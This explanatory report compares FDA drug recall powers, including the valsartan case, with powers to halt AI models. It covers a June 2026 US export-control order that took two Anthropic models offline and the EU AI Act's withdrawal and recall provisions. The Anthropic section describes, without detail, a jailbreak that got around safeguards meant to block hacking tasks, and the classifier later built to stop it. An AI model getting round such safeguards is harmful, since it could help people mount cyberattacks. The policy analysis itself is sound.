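The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, cannot order companies to recall most drugs, even dangerous ones. Ileana Elder, who runs the agency's drug recalls branch, describes a recall as "a voluntary action taken by a company" in FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*. The director of FDA's drug centre had to explain this to Congress after contaminated eye drops from India caused people to lose their sight and killed one person, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group.

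The FDA's terms differ slightly from those used for AI services. Under its recall rules (*21 CFR Part 7*), a recall can include correcting a product where it is, for example by relabelling it. The term "market withdrawal" applies only when a company removes a product over a minor violation or no violation.

### What FDA can order

FDA does have mandatory powers over some products. The table draws on FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* and three U.S. Code provisions on controlled substances, devices and food.

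| Product | What FDA must find | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Biological products, such as vaccines | A batch or other quantity is an imminent or substantial hazard to public health | FDA orders an immediate recall |
| Controlled substances, such as opioids | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | FDA offers to consult the company, then may order it to stop distribution. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days. FDA then cancels the order, continues it until a set date or adds a recall |
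| Medical devices | The same | FDA orders the company to stop distribution and tell health professionals to stop using the device. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days |
| Food, except infant formula | A reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or has an undeclared allergen, and will cause serious harm or death | The company can have an informal hearing before FDA orders a recall. The recall order sets a timetable and requires progress reports |

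The rule for infant formula is stricter. If the FDA determines that adulterated or misbranded formula poses a risk to health, the manufacturer must recall it immediately, and the recall must extend at least to shops.

For controlled substances, the first stage, stopping shipments, is much easier to reverse than the second, a recall. A company that stops shipping a drug on Monday can start again on Thursday if it wins at the hearing. After a recall, it would have to send the drug back out to thousands of pharmacies and persuade patients that it was safe. A regulator can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence when it halts shipments than when it orders a recall.

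None of these powers covers blood pressure pills or most antibiotics, although FDA can order recalls of cosmetics under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority*. Its power over controlled substances dates from a 2018 law on the opioid crisis. Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* notes that a scandal over the blood thinner heparin a decade earlier had not led to any such power.

Congress has not closed the gap. *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal* (Brennan, 2017) reports on one attempt. The latest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March, which would replace "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the 2018 provision. Congress Docket's tracking page, *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), showed no progress after the bill was referred to committee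 on the day it was introduced. In mid-2026 the recall power still covered only controlled substances, according to the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*.

### Why companies agree to recalls

If a company refuses a recall, FDA can ask a court to let it seize the goods or to forbid the company from selling them. FDA generally has enough evidence for such a step before it formally requests a recall. It also prepares two public statements in advance, one announcing that the company has begun a recall and the other that it has refused. Few drug companies would want FDA to publish the second, especially if injured patients might later sue. A company that agrees can usually plan the recall itself and begin without waiting for FDA to review the plan.

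FDA, too, has reason to prefer a recall, because seizure requires finding the goods and going to court, which is slow when a company has sold many lots across the country. But the threat of seizure and bad publicity is probably weaker against a foreign company with little stock or reputation in the United States, and Brennan reported that some companies can refuse a recall.

British practice suggests that cooperation matters even when a regulator has the legal power to compel a recall. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has this power, but *A Guide to Defective Medicinal Products* (MHRA, 2026) explains that the agency rarely uses it because it almost always settles the matter with the company first. The company knows which batches it made and where it sent them, so a regulator needs its help whether the recall is voluntary or compulsory.

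### How a recall works

When a US company recalls a drug, FDA asks it why, how much of the drug it made, how much is probably still in circulation, and how many direct customers it has. A committee of FDA scientists then evaluates the health hazard. It considers whether the product has already hurt anyone, which groups are most at risk, and how likely and how serious the harm would be.

FDA uses this evaluation to assign the recall to one of three classes. Its internal deadlines allow the local office five working days to send in a full recommendation, the committee two more to evaluate the hazard, and the recall unit about two more to decide the class. Classification can therefore take about nine working days after the company supplies its information, which is one reason for the rule that companies should not wait for it.

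The class affects how far down the supply chain the recall goes, which FDA calls its depth. Britain's classes are similar but have time frames for action. *Medicines and Medical Devices Recalls and Notifications*, from the pharmacy support company Numark, and *Alerts, recalls and disposals*, from the pharmacy publication Training Matters, list these time frames.

| Class | Danger, as FDA defines it | Usual depth in the US | UK time frame |
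|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Patients | Immediately, including outside working hours |
| 2 | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pharmacies and shops | 48 hours |
| 3 | Harm is unlikely | Wholesalers | Five days |
| 4 (UK only) | No FDA equivalent | No recall, only a warning to take care | Five days |

The MHRA describes its time frames as advice about priorities, although Training Matters reports that pharmacies' contracts require them to act in time. The agency avoids issuing anything below Class 1 on a Friday, especially before a public holiday. A British manufacturer breaks the law if it starts a recall before telling the regulator, whereas the FDA, in its recall rules, only asks an American company to notify it immediately.

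The company next writes to its direct customers, usually wholesalers. The notice should identify the product and its lot numbers, explain the hazard, and tell customers to stop selling or using it. Customers should report how much they have left and pass the notice on to anyone they supplied. Under the US rules, companies can send the notice by telegram, among other ways. It should preferably use bold red type and should leave out promotional material.

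A notice that passes from company to company can get stuck, so the recalling company carries out "effectiveness checks". It contacts a share of the businesses or people who should have received the notice, and asks whether they did and what they have done about it. There are five levels:

- Level A covers everyone at the chosen depth.
- Level B covers more than 10% but not everyone.
- Level C covers 10%.
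- Level D covers 2%.
- Level E means no checks.

Suppose a recall extends to 5,000 pharmacies. The company would call all of them at Level A, 500 at Level C and 100 at Level D. If it picks 100 at random and all of them have cleared their shelves, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because if 150 of the 5,000 had done nothing, a sample of 100 would still miss all 150 about one time in twenty. That risk may be acceptable for a mislabelled box, but not for a contaminated injection.

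The company also sends FDA progress reports, usually every two to four weeks, on how many customers have replied and how much they have returned. FDA ends the recall when the company has made "all reasonable efforts" and it is reasonable to assume that the product is gone, without requiring proof that every packet has come back. The MHRA doesn't expect companies to recover a set percentage either, because the right figure varies so much between cases.

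### Lot numbers and missing packets

A lot, or batch, is a quantity of a drug that a factory makes together, and its number appears on the packaging. If one lot is faulty, the company can recall it and leave the rest on sale. In June 2025 the MHRA issued a Class 2 recall of an injectable drug because of a printing error on the carton. Only about 14 defective packs had reached pharmacies, according to European Pharmaceutical Review (2025). Without batch numbers, the company might have had to recall every pack of the drug in the country.

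The lot number is useful only if somebody has recorded where each lot went. FDA's recall rules advise companies to keep distribution records for longer than the product's shelf life and expected use. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires packages of most prescription drugs to carry a code with the lot number, expiry date and a unique serial number. Companies must pass on this information when they sell the drug to one another, so a manufacturer that finds a fault can follow the affected packages from wholesaler to pharmacy.

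The Act does not require drugs to be traced beyond the pharmacy. A pharmacist knows which patients received a drug, but may not know which lot each of them received. When the lot is unknown, the MHRA tells pharmacies that they may have to contact every patient who has had the drug since the faulty batch first went on sale. Some of those patients will have moved, thrown the packet away or already taken the pills. FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* acknowledges that a company may be unable to check whether a recall that extends to consumers has worked.

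A recall never recovers every packet of medicine, but a good sales register greatly reduces the number that a company cannot find. The company must keep the register from the first sale, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it during an emergency. A cloud provider already has something similar in its list of customer accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no such list.

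### Valsartan

In July 2018, companies in many countries recalled valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. Some of it contained NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in humans. The source was Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient for many other firms. The contamination probably began when the company changed its manufacturing process in 2012, so patients may have been taking contaminated pills for up to six years. *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* reports that routine checks on each batch did not detect the NDMA, and that chemists found it by chance while running other tests.

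Regulators moved quickly once they knew. Germany announced its recalls on 4 July, and Canada recalled six generic products on 9 July. In Germany, 16 companies recalled batches of more than 30 generic drugs, according to *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany*, and recalls of valsartan and two related drugs continued until March 2019. About 2.25 million Germans were taking valsartan, and *Hypertension trials update* estimates that the recall affected around 40% of them, or roughly 900,000 people.

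The brand was a poor guide to whether the pills were safe, because competing companies had bought the same ingredient. Regulators had to trace the factory's valsartan to the products that contained it. An authority that finds a fault in a widely used AI model would face a similar task, since many companies sell products built on the same model under their own names.

The pills posed a small risk of cancer. The European Medicines Agency estimated that if 100,000 patients took the most contaminated valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years, there could be 22 extra cases of liver cancer over their lifetimes. If the risk rises in proportion to the amount taken, one more month on the pills would add about 0.3 cases per 100,000 patients. A patient who suddenly stopped taking the drug without a replacement could be in more danger from high blood pressure.

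Most patients found a replacement. Jackevicius and her colleagues followed 55,461 people in Ontario aged 65 or over who had been taking recalled valsartan. Within a month, 73.8% had switched to a similar drug and 8.8% to valsartan not covered by the recall, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Examines Effect of Valsartan Recall* (2019). But after three months, 10.7% had not collected any alternative, Medical Xpress (2019) reported. That is about 5,900 people, though some may already have been taking other blood pressure drugs.

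Emergency visits for high blood pressure among these patients rose by 55%, but only 0.17% of the patients, or fewer than 100 people, went, according to Global News' *Recalls of blood pressure drug valsartan led to jump in ER visits*. Some of them would have gone anyway. The rate of hospital admissions for high blood pressure did not change.

A larger American study, *A Retrospective Cohort Study of the 2018 Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls* (Devine, Tadrous and colleagues, 2024), found signs of more serious harm. It compared 76,934 valsartan users with similar patients taking related drugs that were not recalled. In the six months after the recall, the valsartan users had a 22% higher risk of a heart-related event. These events included strokes and heart attacks, but also visits to a doctor or hospital for high blood pressure, so the increase may be mostly in such visits. The two groups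 may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Even so, the study gives regulators good reason to make sure patients have a replacement before they stop taking a recalled drug.

Israel's health ministry followed a crisis procedure when it recalled one company's valsartan from pharmacies. It assembled a team to manage the shortage and worked with the country's four health funds to move patients to other treatments, according to *Drug shortages in Israel, revisited*.

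Recall rules also consider the harm of withdrawing a drug. FDA rules require a recall plan to consider the "continued availability of essential products". For controlled substances, the law forbids FDA to order a recall if the agency determines that the recall would be more dangerous than leaving the drug in use. The MHRA can issue a Class 4 warning instead of a recall when a faulty medicine is in short supply, and it tells patients who suspect a defect not to stop treatment on their own. A hospital that relies on an AI system could face a similar risk if an order switched the system off before staff had another way to do the work.

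## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order had no end date. Anthropic complied within five hours by switching both models off worldwide, including for people the order did not cover.

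### From launch to order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards intended to block hacking tasks.

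Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

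Accounts of that Friday differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. Both accounts could be true if the calls continued after the 90 minutes ran out.

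### How the models went offline

The best public record of the shutdown is a customer's log. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the output of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also posted a notice, which appears in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). The following timeline of the evening of 12 June combines these two sources with Anthropic's own statement.

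| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | – |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chatbot and coding tool | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 answers the script for the last time | 4 h 36 min |
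| 9:59 p.m. | The next request returns an error | 4 h 38 min |

The log covers one customer's access to Fable 5. For Mythos 5, the best evidence is Herrera and Nolan's report that Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 p.m. The AWS notice appeared four hours after the letter, and Willison lost access about half an hour after the notice, so much of the delay may have had legal rather than technical causes.

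Anthropic had to stop the models on other companies' services as well as its own. AWS had offered Fable 5 from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had also offered it. GitHub, which had built Fable 5 into its coding assistant Copilot, suspended the model across all Copilot products the same day (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere, and Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to one of them, Opus 4.8.

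The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in software that depended on Fable 5, running sessions failed while new requests "quietly fell back". A company whose sessions failed would have noticed at once, but one whose new requests fell back might not have known that a different model was handling them.

The order hurt some customers badly. Legion, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. But it had been available to the public for only three days, and most users could go back to the tools they had used the week before. Halting a model that businesses had relied on for a year would probably do much more damage.

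The shutdown is strong evidence that a provider can withdraw a model within hours, even across several resellers, if the model runs on servers that they control. It does not show what would happen if a provider resisted, because Anthropic complied, though it objected publicly. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", but the threat alone would not have stopped a server. The models did not obstruct the shutdown either, so the episode could not test whether anyone can stop a model that does.

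### Export controls as a halt power

Export controls usually work through licences. Once the government decides that an item is sensitive, a company needs permission to send it to certain countries or customers. Some transfers inside the United States also count as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

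The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first consulting the public on a rule. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring an "individually-validated license" before the company supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

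Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order prohibited Anthropic from supplying the models to foreigners without a licence, which it did not have. On paper, the order did not require Anthropic to switch anything off.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is the department's regulations, which let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm notes that the second ground concerns specific countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

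The larger legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer asks Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

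In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit the definition of technology best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.
- **The outputs.** Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items.
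- **Access to the running model.** This matches what Anthropic was told to stop, but has the weakest basis in earlier practice.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called its legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published after Bloomberg released the letter, is more sceptical. It notes that the letter names the models and does not mention particular outputs. The government could argue that access amounts to a release of the technology because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's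 answers one.

Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### What the letter left out

Most of the eight parts of a halt order were missing from this one or badly defined.

| Part | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no supporting facts |
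| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary |
| Addressee | Anthropic only, although other companies also supplied the models |
| Scope | Two named models, for anyone abroad and any foreign national in the United States |
| Deadline | Immediate |
| Verification | None reported |
| Review | A procedure for licence applications, but no reported route for challenging the order itself |
| End or restart | "Until further notice", with no published criteria |

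The missing facts made the order hard to answer, because a company can't show that it has fixed a problem without knowing exactly what the problem is. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what would persuade him to restore access, who would decide and how long it would take. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law sets out for controls on emerging technologies.

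Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision, because "is informed" letters do not require interagency review. Licence applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). An application from Anthropic to resume foreign access would therefore have been reviewed by more agencies than the order that stopped it.

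Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the government for finding a power to switch off AI models without any rules for using it. He calls the order "a standardless export letter" and argues that Congress should set standards and a process if Washington wants to treat advanced models this way. His criticism applies even if the order was lawful and the danger was real. India's suspension rules and the SEC's trading suspension power also let officials act before a hearing, but those orders at least expire.

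Anthropic agrees that the government should have some power of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

### Why a partial order became a worldwide halt

The order left Americans at home free to use both models. They lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

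Blocking users by country would have been much easier. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet address, although users can disguise it. But an internet address in Boston could belong to an American or a French student, and a billing address or payment card would not show which. Even a foreign passport is inconclusive, because its holder may be a permanent US resident, whom the order did not cover.

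To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each user. An ordinary driving licence would not have been enough, because many foreigners hold one. Checking the documents could have caused a long delay. If, for example, 100 million people had submitted documents and software had approved 99% of them, staff would have had to check the remaining million. At five minutes each, this would have taken about 83,000 hours, or roughly two weeks for 1,000 full-time reviewers, on top of the time needed to build the system.

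Business customers would have been even harder to check. Anthropic can identify the company that holds an account, but not necessarily the person behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign staff may use a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools, AI agents or software that routes requests automatically. If the wholesaler in the earlier example had one Canadian in its finance department, its use of the invoice agent might have broken the order. The wholesaler would have had to check its own employees and then promise Anthropic that no one else could use the agent.

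Identity checks would also have reduced users' privacy. Anthropic already required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Collecting identity documents as well could have linked a named person to a month of conversations and created an attractive target for thieves. A specialist company could have checked the documents and told Anthropic only whether each user qualified, but it would still have had to handle the passports.

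PixelMind AI (2026) reports that a revised privacy policy, due to take effect on 8 July, allowed Anthropic to collect images of government identity documents. The site presents the change as a response to the order, but that is an inference. The policy was due to take effect nearly four weeks after the order, too late to prevent the shutdown.

The government may have wanted a worldwide halt all along. In a post reproduced by Backlist, a Wall Street Journal reporter wrote that Amodei told Lutnick the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If a worldwide halt was the aim, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to stop a company from serving Americans at home, which export law does not directly allow. Better identity checks would then have defeated the order's purpose.

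### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made most of the government's public case. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic had called models of this class too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so officials had reason to worry when someone got past those safeguards in the first week.

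Officials had other worries too. After the government approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, Anthropic added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

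Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company later tested other models on the same material. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had worked with US and British government testers before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

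Anthropic ran the later tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but they are more specific than anything the government has made public. The tests suggest that the reported jailbreak was minor. They do not rule out a worse one, and a government might reasonably act before someone finds it. Anthropic objects that probably no AI model can resist every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

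Some critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to allow certain military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. European politicians worried more about their dependence on American companies, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that somebody else can cut off. The order cut Europeans off without notice, but Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that they should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.

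### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington within days, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The order was first eased on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

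The second letter was much easier to comply with because it named organisations. Anthropic could turn on an approved organisation's account without asking about the nationality of each person who worked there. Fable 5, which had a huge number of public users, stayed offline.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, after the public had been without it for about two and a half weeks. The cloud companies got it back a little later. Most Mythos 5 users outside the approved US group still had to wait because Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.

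Before service resumed, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding. Anthropic says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

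Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may have mattered more to officials than the classifier, which addresses only one technique.

### From halting models to approving releases

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which developers show the government their most advanced models before release. The executive order expressly said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. But once the government had forced one company to withdraw a model, other developers had good reason not to treat its requests as purely voluntary.

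OpenAI was the first to face this choice. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the delay as a sign that the government was not singling out Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

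The administration reportedly finished the framework for this programme in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standards a model must meet, or whether the government applies them equally to competing companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills to put such a power into law.

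## Halt powers already in force in the European Union and Asia

The EU's AI Act has separate halt powers for AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026), can perform many tasks and be built into many products. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises the models. By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have used the Act to take an AI service off the market. Italy's data protection authority took one off the market in 2023, under a privacy law that does not mention AI.

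### Orders against AI systems

Article 79 gives the main power over systems to each country's market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. If the authority has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must tell the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

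The 15-day limit applies only to the company's response, and the authority has no deadline for its evaluation. Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, the company also normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the authority decides, although the authority can skip this step in an emergency.

If the company does not act in time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled there. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take similar steps. If somebody does, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the measure stands. For practices that the Act prohibits, the period for objecting is 30 days and the Commission has 60 days to decide.

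Suppose a German authority finds on 1 March 2028 that a recruitment program breaks the rules. The developer must act by 22 March at the latest. If it does nothing and Germany bans the program that day, other countries can object until 22 June, and the Commission may take until 22 September to settle the dispute. The ban protects people in Germany in the meantime, but the program could stay on sale in France for six months after the ban.

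The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. National authorities still supervise an invoice agent that a software company has built on another company's model. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

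The AI Office can withdraw or recall the systems it supervises, after notifying the authorities in the countries affected. If a company ignores a corrective order, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A company with sales of €100 million a day could owe up to €5 million a day.

### Duties that need no order

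Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to act without waiting for an order. If the provider has reason to think that the system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system is dangerous, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. But if the provider believes that the dangerous system complies with the Act, Article 20 doesn't require it to switch the system off.

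Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement matters most for agents, because a button that cuts off an agent between two linked payments would stop it but might not leave the accounts in a safe state.

EU law does not require such a button for many agents. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that pays a wholesaler's suppliers probably falls outside it.

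### What applies now

The Act's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 79: orders against AI systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93: restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | The Commission | 2 August 2026 |
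| Interim measures against a general-purpose model | The Commission | 10 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 20: stop procedure and duty to correct | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The delay also weakens Article 79, because an authority can order a withdrawal under it only if a system breaks a rule that already applies. The rules that apply now are mainly the transparency rules and the list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026 the list has included systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An authority that found a dangerously unreliable recruitment program today would probably have to use another law.

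Even after the new dates, the Act will exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that launches a system in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Many countries were also slow to prepare, and a halt power is of little use in a country that has not decided who will exercise it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the single point of contact for market surveillance.

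### Recalling a general-purpose model

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that earned most of its income from one model might prefer the fine to a long withdrawal, and the rules on models, unlike those on systems, do not clearly provide for daily penalties.

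The Commission would normally build up to such a request in stages:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert.
3. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter.
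4. Otherwise the Commission requests a measure, and can open proceedings for a fine if the provider does not comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and host servers for an evaluation, and require the provider to turn off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

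The Commission must evaluate a model before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The article also sets no deadline for the provider, no method of verifying that the model has stopped and no test for letting it return. On these points it is hardly more specific than the June 2026 US order, although the provider has clearer procedural rights.

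The implementing regulation adds an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation came into force. The article that creates the power sets no maximum duration.

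A provider could challenge this power in court, arguing that the Commission gave itself a power that the EU's legislators had not. The Act's own articles on enforcement against model providers do not mention interim measures, and the Commission created them in a regulation meant to settle procedural details. The Commission would also need evidence of an infringement, so it could not use the power against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

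### What a recall means for a hosted model

The Act defines "recall" for AI systems but not for models. For a hosted model, a recall would presumably mean disabling customers' access. Article 93 binds only the provider, so the provider would also have to get cloud companies and customers to stop running their own copies.

Because the Act regulates supply to the EU market, a provider could probably comply with a recall by blocking customers in Europe and continuing to serve everyone else. This would be much easier than sorting customers by nationality, which Anthropic was unable to do in June.

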